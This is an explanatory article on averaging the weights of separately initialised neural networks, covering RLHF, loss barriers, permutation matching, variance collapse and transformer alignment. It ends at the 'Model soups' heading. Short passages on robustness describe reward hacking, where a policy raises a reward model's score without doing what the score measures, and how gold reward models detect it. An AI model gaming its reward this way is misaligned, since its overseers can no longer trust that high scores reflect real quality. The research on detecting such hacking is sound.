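# Averaging the Weights of Differently Initialised Models to Build Robust Policies

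## What is averaged, and what a different initialisation means

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one by taking the mean of their corresponding weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. If a connection has weight 0.2 in one network and 0.6 in another, it has weight 0.4 in the average. For M networks of the same architecture the whole operation is

θ̄ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M) / M

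where each θ is the full list of one network's weights. The new network costs as much to run as a single member. Nothing guarantees that it works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and the midpoint between two good settings can be a useless one. Whether that happens depends a great deal on the members' initialisation, meaning the weights from which a training run starts, either random or taken from an earlier model.

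AI alignment work usually tries to improve a policy, which is a model viewed as a rule for choosing outputs or actions given an input. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and it is aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users intend. Averaging is appealing because separately trained models make different mistakes, and an average might cancel some of them. But the more two models differ, the less likely their average is to work. Averaging models with different initialisations brings both the possible benefit and the risk.

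### How a language model becomes a policy

Pre-training is the first and longest training stage, done on broad data before any fine-tuning. A language model at this stage learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), so it continues whatever text it is given. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes off topic to senators, gambling law and calendar trivia. A model that has also been through the later stages answers in two sentences.

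*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied those later stages to GPT-3. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), hired labellers wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the model was trained further on them. The second stage produced a reward model, which scores responses. Labellers ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a version of the SFT model that outputs a single number was trained on these rankings to score preferred replies higher. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trained the policy to produce replies that the reward model scores higher.

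If r(x, y) is the score for reply y to prompt x, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer reply y⁺ to reply y⁻ with probability

σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training raises the probability of the choices that people actually made. Only the gap between scores enters the formula, so the scores have no fixed zero, which makes trouble for anyone who wants to compare several reward models.

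Maximising r alone tends to go wrong, since r is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. The usual objective therefore has a second term:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the policy in training, and the expectation runs over prompts x and the policy's own replies y. RLHF penalises π for moving away from the reference policy π₀, also called the anchor, which is normally the SFT model that π started as. The KL divergence measures how far π's output probabilities have moved from those of π₀, by averaging log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over replies drawn from π. A reply that has become ten times as likely as it was under π₀ contributes log 10, about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from its reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the anchor but lowers the reward it reaches. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already contains this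 penalty, and *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), a method for merging separately trained policies, starts from the same objective.

The usual argument for the KL penalty is that the reward model's scores are reliable only near the limited range of replies it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the penalty as a way to keep the policy near that range. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, are less satisfied with it because it does not correct the reward model's errors, the preference data generally come from a model other than the anchor, and a policy should leave the anchor wherever the improvement is real. Another possible remedy is averaging, which researchers have tried with each of the three networks in the objective (r, π₀ and π).

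RLHF is also now only one component of post-training. In his September 2026 edition, Lambert places it alongside SFT and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with verifiable answers.

### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

The older way to combine models is a prediction ensemble, which runs several models and combines their outputs. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) start M networks (five by default) from different random weights, train each on the full dataset in its own random order, and average the predicted probabilities. They also tested an older method of making members differ, which trains each on its own random resample of the data, and it made results worse; a resample holds only about 63% of the distinct examples. The spread of the members' predictions serves as a measure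 of uncertainty, and their ensembles showed more uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data.

Averaging the weights loses that spread. Suppose five reward models score one reply 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another reply 2. Both replies have a mean of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, one of several cautious rules that Eisenstein and colleagues tried, gives the first reply 0 and the second 2. An averaged network produces only one score per reply, which doesn't show whether its members would have agreed.

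What it offers in return is a lower running cost.

| | Prediction ensemble of M models | Weight average of M models |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | M | M |
| Sets of weights in memory | M | 1 |
| Forward passes per input | M | 1 |
| Disagreement among members | Measurable | Lost, unless the members run as well |
| Same architecture needed | No | Yes |

With five models of 7 billion weights each, the ensemble holds 35 billion weights in memory and the average holds 7 billion. The difference matters most for reward models, which have to score every reply the policy tries during training. In *WARM*, a method for averaging reward models, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) object to ensembles in practice mainly because memory and computation grow linearly with the number of models. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations,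 notes that parallel hardware shortens the wait but leaves total computation and storage the same. Neither ensembling nor averaging reduces training. Ramé and colleagues say that WARP takes a lot of computation to train because each round needs several reinforcement-learning runs.

It is unclear how useful the lost spread was. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* warns that members that converge to highly correlated solutions give a narrow spread even when they are all wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found this with reward models. They trained a dialogue policy against an ensemble of five, and it came to write about half of its replies as lists, although only about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists. All five reward models favoured lists, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the problem.

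People often call the weight average an ensemble too, and for members that lie close together the name is fair. Write f(θ) for the output, on some fixed input, of a network with weights θ. Near the average θ̄, the output of member m is approximately

f(θₘ) ≈ f(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄) · (θₘ − θ̄)

Averaging over all M members makes the last term vanish, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The mean of the members' outputs therefore equals the output of the model with averaged weights, up to terms that grow with the squared distance between members. Ramé and colleagues use this expansion in WARM, and in their tests averaging weights and averaging outputs give nearly the same accuracy.

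The approximation fails for members that lie far apart. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) therefore attach a condition to averaging in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. In their slides on the same work, Entezari and colleagues say that the members of an ensemble "in weight space" must compute different functions and lie in one basin, a region of weights where every point on the straight line between two good solutions is also good.

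### The loss barrier

Researchers can check that condition directly. Let L(θ) be the loss, or error, of a network with weights θ on some dataset, and move in a straight line between two trained networks θ₁ and θ₂. Entezari and colleagues define the loss barrier as

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L( αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂ ) − [ αL(θ₁) + (1−α)L(θ₂) ] }, with α between 0 and 1

The first term is the loss at a point on the line. The square bracket is the loss that point would have if the loss changed linearly from one end to the other. Two networks have linear mode connectivity when B is close to zero (a "mode" is a low-loss solution). The plain average of two networks is at α = ½. In the experiments of Entezari and colleagues, the barrier at that point was within 0.0001 of the maximum, so the plain average was about as bad as any point on the line.

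Both outcomes occur in a network with just two weights, u and v. The network multiplies its input x by u and then by v, so its output is uvx. If the correct output for x = 1 is 1, the loss is (uv − 1)², which is zero when (u, v) is (1, 1), (2, ½) or (−1, −1).

The midpoint of (1, 1) and (2, ½) is (1.5, 0.75). Its output is 1.125 and its loss is about 0.016, the highest on that path, so there is practically no barrier. The midpoint of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is (0, 0), a network that outputs 0 for every input, so the loss and the barrier are both 1. A prediction ensemble of these two networks would have output exactly 1.

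Flipping both signs changed the weights but not the function. Real networks can be mismatched like this in far more ways because of permutation symmetry, which means that reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs.

Published barrier figures are not always comparable. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtract the plain mean of the two end errors from the highest error on the path, and treat anything under 2 percentage points as no barrier. This older definition agrees with the newer one when the end points are equally good. For networks with errors of 8% and 14%, and an error that changes evenly between them, the older formula gives 14 − 11 = 3 points and the newer one gives zero. Either figure also applies only to the dataset it was measured on, so a flat path on a summarisation test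 is weak evidence about arithmetic.

### Three meanings of a different initialisation

The phrase covers at least three situations, and results from one often fail to carry over to another.

In the most demanding case, the members start pre-training from separate random weights. They share an architecture and perhaps a data source, but no training history. For large language models this means paying for pre-training several times, so few people do it. Eisenstein and colleagues did it with T5, a Google language model, at sizes of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights. They pre-trained five copies at each size, with a seed that set both the initial weights and the sample of data, and then fine-tuned each copy five times into a reward model. On a summarisation task, they had the reward models pick the best of several candidate replies, and a larger reward model judged the picks against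 the SFT model's own output. At the largest size, an ensemble whose members had different pre-trainings won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed and an average of 85.3% for a single reward model. Separate pre-training seems to produce useful diversity, but these ensembles combined predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging the weights would have worked.

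In a milder case, the members start from different weights that all descend from one pre-trained model. They might start from several fine-tuned versions of it, or from several checkpoints (saved states) along one SFT run, an option that WARM (Ramé et al.) explores. The differences between these starting weights are small compared with what the members inherit in common. The averaging methods shown to work on language-model policies vary the starting point only in this way, if at all.

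Members with the same starting weights but a different random seed or data order do not differ in initialisation, although they often get grouped with members that do. Examples include the fine-tuning seeds of Eisenstein and colleagues and the parallel runs within one round of WARP, which all start from identical weights. However, a reward model needs a new output layer, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes filling it with random values, so a new seed can change the starting point of that layer. In WARM, Ramé and colleagues reduce this problem by first training the new layer on the existing features.

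Averaging can fail even when the members start from identical weights. Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a randomly initialised image classifier and trained them with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. For every network except the smallest, the error on the line between the trained copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. This rise disappeared when the researchers trained the network for a while before copying it. A small network (ResNet-20, on the image dataset CIFAR-10) needed 3% of its training before copying, and a larger one (ResNet-50, on ImageNet) needed 20%.

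Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, saw the same contrast with fine-tuning. Two classifiers fine-tuned from one pre-trained network had no barrier between them, while two trained from random weights did, even when they started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pair also ended up closer together in weight space. On clip-art images they were 178 units apart, against 822 for the pair trained from scratch. On chest X-rays the gap was much smaller, 200 against 255, so distance alone is probably a poor guide to whether there is a barrier. The members appear to need a shared stretch of training rather than a shared starting point, at least for image classifiers of that period.

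### What counts as robust

"Robust" can mean three things for an averaged model, and a method may deliver one without the others.

One is performance on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data. Ordinary validation scores are a poor guide to it. The 25 largest T5 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for summarisation had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a mean of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

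Another is resistance to noisy labels. Human preferences are inconsistent. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A model that resists noise learns the general pattern in such data without memorising the errors. Experimenters can test this by swapping a known share of the labels before training.

The last is resistance to reward hacking, where a policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Detecting it takes a second judge. In a common set-up, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces to work from 2023, a large "gold" reward model stands in for the human. A smaller reward model is trained to imitate the gold model, and its scores are used to train the policy. Hacking shows up when the smaller model's score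 keeps rising while the gold score falls. How much hacking is detected depends on the judge, however. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data as the ones under test, then with a general language model that had never seen those data, and the language model revealed more hacking.

Whether an averaged policy keeps its members' abilities is separate from all of these. RLHF alone can erode skills acquired in pre-training. OpenAI's InstructGPT models, for example, scored worse on public language benchmarks until the developers mixed some pre-training updates back in. A fair test of an averaged policy therefore includes tasks not used in fine-tuning and compares its scores with the members' own.

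## Networks trained from separate random initialisations

A very small network is enough to show why the plain average fails when two networks share no training history. It takes one number x and has two hidden units. Each unit applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), the network computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

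One unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative inputs. A second training run could just as easily produce them in the opposite order, giving a network with input weights (−1, 1) and the same output weights that also computes |x|. The average of the two networks has input weights (0, 0), so it outputs 0 for every x.

The output shrinks steadily as the weights move from either network toward the midpoint between them. With a share α of the first network and 1−α of the second, the input weights are (2α−1, 1−2α) and the output is |2α−1|·|x|. The output is half of |x| at α = ¾ and zero at the midpoint. Swapping the second network's units before averaging makes its weights identical to the first network's, so the average computes |x| again.

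Larger networks have this permutation symmetry in every hidden layer. To reorder the units of layer ℓ, apply a permutation matrix P to the weights and biases (constant offsets) that feed the layer, and undo it in the weights that read from the layer:

W′ₗ = P Wₗ,  b′ₗ = P bₗ,  W′ₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁ Pᵀ

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 ways to reorder the hidden units of a network with three hidden layers of 512 units without changing its output, and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a common image classifier. The random seed alone determines which ordering a training run reaches, so two runs with different seeds almost certainly reach different ones.

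### The single-basin conjecture

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that this mismatch accounts for practically all of the barrier between separately trained networks. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, give the formal version. For sufficiently wide networks (those with enough units per layer), there is a set S of solutions and a rule Q that assigns a permutation to each solution, such that for any θ₁ and θ₂ in S

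B( P(θ₁, Q(θ₁)), θ₂ ) ≈ 0

Here B is the loss barrier and P(θ₁, Q(θ₁)) is the first network with its units reordered. Under the conjecture, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, also finds a solution in S with high probability.

Read literally, this claim requires one permutation of θ₁ to work for every θ₂ in S, including θ₁ itself, because the permutation depends on θ₁ alone. A low-loss path would then run straight from θ₁ to its own reordered copy and from there straight to θ₂, even though neither end point had been reordered. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out this odd consequence and defines a weaker property, in which the permutation may depend on both networks. Most experiments match one pair of networks at a time, which tests only the weaker property.

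The original evidence was thin. Ainsworth and colleagues note that it rested largely on a statistical similarity between the barriers separating independently trained networks and those separating randomly shuffled copies of one network. This similarity would also appear if every pair had a barrier that no permutation could remove. The direct demonstration covered only a network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. In other cases, Entezari and colleagues used a search method that took several days and reduced barriers only modestly. They also found that the barrier left after matching shrinks as networks get wider and grows sharply as they get deeper.

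Theory supports part of this picture. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that for a family of linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar function, all zero-loss solutions are connected once permutations are allowed. The paths may be curved, however, so the proof does not establish whether averaging works. It also requires at least two units in each hidden layer, which excludes the network uvx, with solutions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because its single hidden unit has nothing to swap with. For straight paths, *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) cites a 2023 proof that the barrier vanishes if a permutation brings the two sets of weights close enough together. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, show that in two-layer ReLU networks the barrier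 after permutation falls, rises and falls again as width grows, a pattern called double descent.

The conjecture would be false without its restriction to SGD solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks by hand that perfectly solve the toy problem of deciding whether a point has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two units. One checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. All four ways of reordering the units leave a barrier, because a permutation cannot move a feature from one layer to another. These networks don't refute the conjecture, because no training run produced them. Refuting it would be very hard, since failing to find a good permutation among 10^55109 possibilities doesn't show that none exists.

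### Matching units in Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed much faster ways to find a good permutation. They trained pairs of networks, A and B, from different random weights and with the data in different orders, then reordered B's units to resemble A's.

Activation matching runs both networks on the same training examples, records the output of every hidden unit, and finds the one-to-one pairing of units in each layer with the highest total similarity between outputs. For the two |x| networks and the inputs 1 and −1, A's units output (1, 0) and (0, 1), while B's output (0, 1) and (1, 0). Measured by inner products, the existing order scores 0 and the swapped order scores 2, so the method swaps B's units. Finding the best pairing is a linear assignment problem, which fast algorithms can solve exactly. The best pairing in one layer does not depend on the pairings in the others,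 so each layer needs solving only once.

Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the permutations that maximise the inner product of the two full lists of weights:

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨W_Lᴬ, W_LᴮP_{L−1}ᵀ⟩

Reordering leaves the length of B's weight list unchanged, so maximising the inner product also minimises the distance between the networks. For the |x| networks the sum is 0 in the existing order and 4 after the swap. Each permutation appears in two neighbouring terms, which makes the layers depend on one another. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP-hard with more than two layers of weights, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known, and they approximate it as follows:

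1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
2. Pick a layer and hold the order of all the others fixed. The best order for that layer is now an ordinary assignment problem, which compares both the incoming and the outgoing weights of each unit.
3. Reorder the layer, then go through the remaining layers in random order.
4. Repeat the whole pass until nothing changes.

This took 3 seconds for the three-layer network and 33 seconds for ResNet50 on a single graphics card. When Ainsworth and colleagues stopped after one pass, the midpoint between two ResNet50s classified about 7% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large benchmark with 1,000 classes, compared with 51% when the algorithm ran to completion. Training the permutation directly to lower the midpoint's loss gave the best results, but it took much more computation and the improvement over weight matching was fairly small.

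On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 units. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary ResNet20s kept a barrier after weight matching, but the barrier fell to zero as the researchers widened the networks. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) describes the successful networks as 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet50s by 67%.

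Ainsworth and colleagues report that the method fails on networks that are too narrow, on VGG networks (an older convolutional design) trained on MNIST, and on some simple networks trained with an unsuitable optimiser setting. It also fails on ConvNeXt, an image architecture whose layers have unusually few permutation symmetries. For narrow networks, they couldn't tell whether the search was missing a good permutation or some other symmetry was involved.

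Ainsworth and colleagues also could not find linear connectivity early in training by matching the networks as they were at that stage. However, they report that Benzing and colleagues (2022) took a permutation found at the end of training, applied it at initialisation, and found that the networks were connected there. If so, the units' eventual roles may depend partly on their random starting weights, and the early failures could mean that the search missed a suitable permutation. Whether a single permutation could align two runs throughout training remains open, because connectivity at the start and end doesn't establish it for every step in between. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* names the stronger property, in which one permutation must work for several pairs of networks at once.

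### Variance collapse and its repair

Even well-matched units are not identical, and Jordan and colleagues found that this is enough to ruin the average of a deep network. Consider a pair of matched units in the first hidden layer. Let X₁ and X₂ be their values before the activation function, across many inputs. The corresponding unit in the averaged network has the value (X₁ + X₂)/2. If both have the same variance, then

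Var( (X₁ + X₂)/2 ) = ½ (1 + corr(X₁, X₂)) · Var(X₁)

Averaging two perfectly matched units, which have a correlation of 1, loses no variance. Jordan and colleagues typically measured a correlation of about 0.4 between matched units, so averaging them keeps 70% of the variance. The unmatched |x| networks are the extreme case, because their paired units receive x and −x, which have a correlation of −1, and averaging leaves no variance.

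The formula is exact only in the first layer, but the loss of variation appears to compound across layers. If every layer kept 70% of the variation, ten layers would keep about 3%. In a 35-layer network, the researchers found almost no variation left in the final layers, which produced nearly the same values for every input. They call this variance collapse, and it explains why the barrier grows with depth.

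Their remedy, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each affected unit in the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the average of those in the parents:

E[X] = ½(E[X₁] + E[X₂]),  std(X) = ½(std(X₁) + std(X₂))

The procedure first measures these statistics in both parents. It then inserts temporary normalisation layers into the averaged network, sets them to the target values, and runs about 5,000 training examples through the network to find how much correction each unit needs. Finally, it folds the corrections into the existing weights, so the repaired network has the same architecture as before and takes the same compute to run.

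Jordan and colleagues give these accuracies for the midpoint between two separately trained networks:

| Networks | Data | Units matched | Matched, then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20, 8× width, BatchNorm | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet20, 8× width, LayerNorm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | under 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | under 1% | 56.5% |
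| ResNet50, double width | ImageNet | under 1% | 64.2% |

The ResNet18 parents scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so their repaired average came close to matching them. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet50 still had a barrier of 20.1 percentage points, and doubling the width reduced it to 12.9. Harder data seem to require wider networks, and none of the networks in these experiments was wide enough to eliminate the ImageNet barrier.

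The ResNet20 rows also resolve an apparent contradiction. Singh and Jaggi (2020) still found a 16-point barrier between ResNets on CIFAR-10 after using a more flexible matching method, whereas Ainsworth and colleagues reported almost none. Jordan and colleagues noticed that the Git Re-Basin networks used LayerNorm instead of BatchNorm, the standard way to keep signals at a steady scale in a ResNet. LayerNorm recalculates the scale for each input and so partly undoes the collapse. After training, BatchNorm uses stored statistics, which are wrong for the averaged network. Ainsworth and colleagues later recalculated those statistics in their ImageNet experiment, and their 51% figure includes the correction.

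REPAIR supports the conjecture only with qualifications. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a rescaled network no longer lies strictly on the line between the two original networks, and that standard networks of practical width seem to need the rescaling.

### Whether the average improves on its parents

A zero barrier means only that the average is no worse than expected from its parent networks. This is a weak result for anyone averaging models to make them more robust, because either parent alone would have been as good and needed half as much training.

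Ainsworth and colleagues found a limited improvement on MNIST when they merged five networks trained from different seeds. The test loss fell by about 43%, from an average of 0.129 to 0.073, but accuracy dropped slightly, to 98.3%, when every parent had scored at least 98.5%. Both can happen because confident mistakes raise the loss more than hesitant ones, and the merged network made a few more errors but with less confidence. In a related test with 32 networks, each trained on a random half of the data, the merged network's confidence matched its actual success rate much better than its parents' did. Ainsworth and colleagues take the lower loss as a sign of better out-of-distribution performance, which seems premature because they measured it on MNIST's ordinary test images.

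In an experiment closer to a test of robustness, Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, so that one network saw mostly the first 50 classes and the other mostly the rest. Tested on all the classes, the merged network had a lower loss than either original network but was no more accurate. An ensemble of the two networks' predictions did better, as did a single network trained on all the data. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with REPAIR and reached a loss of 1.30, compared with 1.73 originally, though part of the gain came from using stronger networks. In these experiments, averaging combined knowledge from two skewed datasets although the networks had not shared a training run.

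To merge more than two networks, the Git Re-Basin procedure matches one network at a time to the mean of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that this mean, before any matching, is a plain average of unrelated networks and is probably useless as a target. It proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one network remains. Eight networks, for example, need seven merges in three rounds. This method takes more computation, but every merge starts from two networks that should each lie in a basin.

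Kiss and colleagues looked for the best point on the line between two matched networks. They found accuracy peaks close to the two ends, where the mixture is roughly 90% one network and 10% the other, and a drop towards the midpoint, although the name *BUMP* stands for "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak". The researchers trained 100 ResNet20s on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths, matched them in 50 pairs, and used the training data to choose the mixing proportion. The average gain over the nearer parent was 0.05 percentage points at 4 times the normal width, 0.12 at 8 times and 0.18 at 16 times. These gains were tiny but consistent, and they grew when the parents were less accurate. After the researchers deleted 95% of the weights, which cut the parents' accuracy to about 75%, the gain was about 1.5 points.

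The improvement depends on moving towards another trained and matched network. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no improvement, and mixing in an unmatched network in the same proportion slightly lowered accuracy. Yet the second network's specific knowledge seems to contribute little. On the widest networks, the mixture corrected about 60 of the nearer parent's mistakes per 10,000 test images. In about 41 of those cases, the corrected answer matched the other parent's top choice, but it also matched an unrelated third network's top choice in about 39. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the second network acts as a kind of informed regulariser, smoothing the first network's decisions without passing on its own.

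Prediction ensembles also remain more accurate than weight mixtures. When Kiss and colleagues tuned the mixing on separate validation images, the parents averaged 94.96% accuracy, the best weight mixture reached 95.16%, and combining the two networks' outputs reached 95.79%. The weight mixture's gain over the parents was thus about a quarter of the ensemble's. Adding a weight mixture to the ensemble raised accuracy to 95.85%, but that again requires running two networks.

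### Why transformers need more than permutations

Most of the networks discussed so far are image classifiers built from convolutions or plain layers. Modern language models are transformers, and reordering their units removes only part of the barrier. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the other ways of changing a transformer's weights without affecting its output.

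A transformer alternates between feed-forward layers and attention layers, in which each token gathers information from other tokens. The feed-forward layers have ordinary hidden units, so permutations are the right tool there. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and the order of the heads doesn't matter because the layer adds up their outputs. Inside a head there is more freedom. The scores that decide where a head looks depend only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ of two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix M,

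(W_Q M)(W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

so two heads can behave identically with completely different individual matrices. The same holds for the two matrices that determine what information a head passes on. Theus and colleagues handle this by comparing the products.

The remaining freedom is in the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A common normalisation step, RMSNorm, divides this vector by a multiple of its length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length. For example, (3, 4) can be rotated to (5, 0), and both have length 5. If all the weights that write to the stream apply a rotation, and all the weights that read from it undo the rotation, the output stays the same. A ReLU would break this symmetry because it treats each coordinate separately, but none is applied directly to the stream. LayerNorm can be rewritten as RMSNorm with some adjustments to neighbouring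 weights. Two training runs can therefore store the same information along different axes, and a permutation can't undo a general rotation because it only reorders the axes.

Theus and colleagues extend weight matching by pairing the feed-forward units and the attention heads, and fitting one rotation (or reflection) for the whole residual stream. In a further step called learned matching, they mix the aligned networks with a random share between 0.4 and 0.6, measure the mixture's loss on training data, and adjust the permutations and the rotation to lower it. They do not train the original weights further. The reordered, rotated network still computes exactly what it did before, so the adjustments change only what the mixture computes.

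They tested this on two kinds of small transformer, each trained from scratch. The Vision Transformers had six layers, eight heads and 256 numbers in the residual stream, and learned CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 from four random seeds. The two language models followed the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with six layers, eight heads and a residual stream of 512. A rough count from these dimensions gives about 45 million weights. They trained on BookCorpus, a collection of books, for five passes over the data. The loss barriers on test data were:

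| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 design, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream permuted only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows support the argument about rotations, since the procedures are otherwise the same. Learned matching also needs to start from the weight-matching solution. On the vision models, it removed the barrier within one or two passes over the data with that start, but a barrier remained after 15 passes without it.

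For the vision models, the averaged network was no worse than expected from its parents. The score of zero doesn't show that it was better, because a flat path and one that dips in the middle both score zero. Theus and colleagues describe the mixtures as fully functional along the path and do not claim that the midpoint beats both parents. Kiss and colleagues count the curves published by Theus and colleagues among those that show small gains near the ends of the path.

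The loss barrier for the language models did not reach zero. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, a barrier of 0.41 means that the correct next token receives about a third less probability at the worst point on the path than it would without a barrier (e^−0.41 ≈ 0.66, as a geometric average over tokens). Without alignment, it would receive about 1/77 of its no-barrier probability, so the method removed most of the barrier. But a model that assigns a third less probability to correct tokens has lost some of its abilities.

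Theus and colleagues also tried "soft" permutations, which can match one unit to a blend of several. These often improved the midpoint of the vision models but slightly changed what the aligned parent computes. Averaging normally requires identical architectures. A rotation can also embed a small residual stream in a larger one, which loosens this requirement a little and let them align vision models of widths 256 and 512. Loss rose near the smaller model, and they had to shift the mixing shares towards the larger one to find a path without a barrier.

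None of these networks is a current large language model or a policy trained with RLHF. Theus and colleagues cite earlier work that matched separately trained BERT models, Google's 2018 text encoders, which lowered the barrier but did not remove it. They say they used a reduced GPT-2 because their resources were limited, and they propose testing larger and newer language models next. Their method also covers only pairs of models trained on the same task. Extending it to policies would mean pre-training at least two language models separately, whereas models fine-tuned from one pre-trained network can often be averaged without matching.

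## Image classifiers fine-tuned from one pre-trained network

Networks that share part of their training can often be averaged without matching their units first. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy separately. The error barrier between the copies disappeared when k was large enough. To find the smallest sufficient k, the researchers measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the trained copies.

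LeNet, the smallest network, passed with no shared training (k = 0). VGG-16 needed shared training for 1.5% of its run on CIFAR-10, half as much as ResNet-20, and Inception-v3 needed it for 16% on ImageNet, slightly less than ResNet-50. Size alone doesn't explain the order, since VGG-16 has about 50 times as many weights as ResNet-20.

Copies made later also have less training time left to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. To check this, Frankle and colleagues gave every pair of copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after the split, whatever the value of k. The barriers were the same, so the result apparently depends on the state of the network when it is copied. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small perturbations early in training reliably separate otherwise identical runs, though this sensitivity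 fades quickly.

### From shared training to shared pre-training

Fine-tuning resembles the copying experiment with a very large k, except that the task changes when the network is copied. The image classifiers that Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned generally stayed connected, although adapting to the new task might have broken the connection. Some networks on the line between two classifiers were slightly more accurate than both of those classifiers.

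The fine-tuned networks also kept much the same features. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the internal activations of pairs of ResNet-50s on chest X-rays, using an index that equals 1 when features are equivalent. In the first block of layers, the index was 0.82 for two networks fine-tuned from one pre-trained network and 0.01 for two trained from random weights. Fine-tuned pairs also differed less in which images they got wrong. This similarity probably helps keep the averaged network usable, but it leaves fewer independent mistakes for averaging to cancel.

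*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), however, found that text classifiers fine-tuned from one pre-trained model on tasks such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases fell into a few basins instead of one. Models in different basins tended to generalise differently to unfamiliar text. Applying the Git Re-Basin methods to the units within each attention head left their order unchanged, so a mismatch in ordering probably doesn't explain the separation. A shared pre-trained model therefore makes averaging much more likely to work but doesn't guarantee it.

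### Model soups

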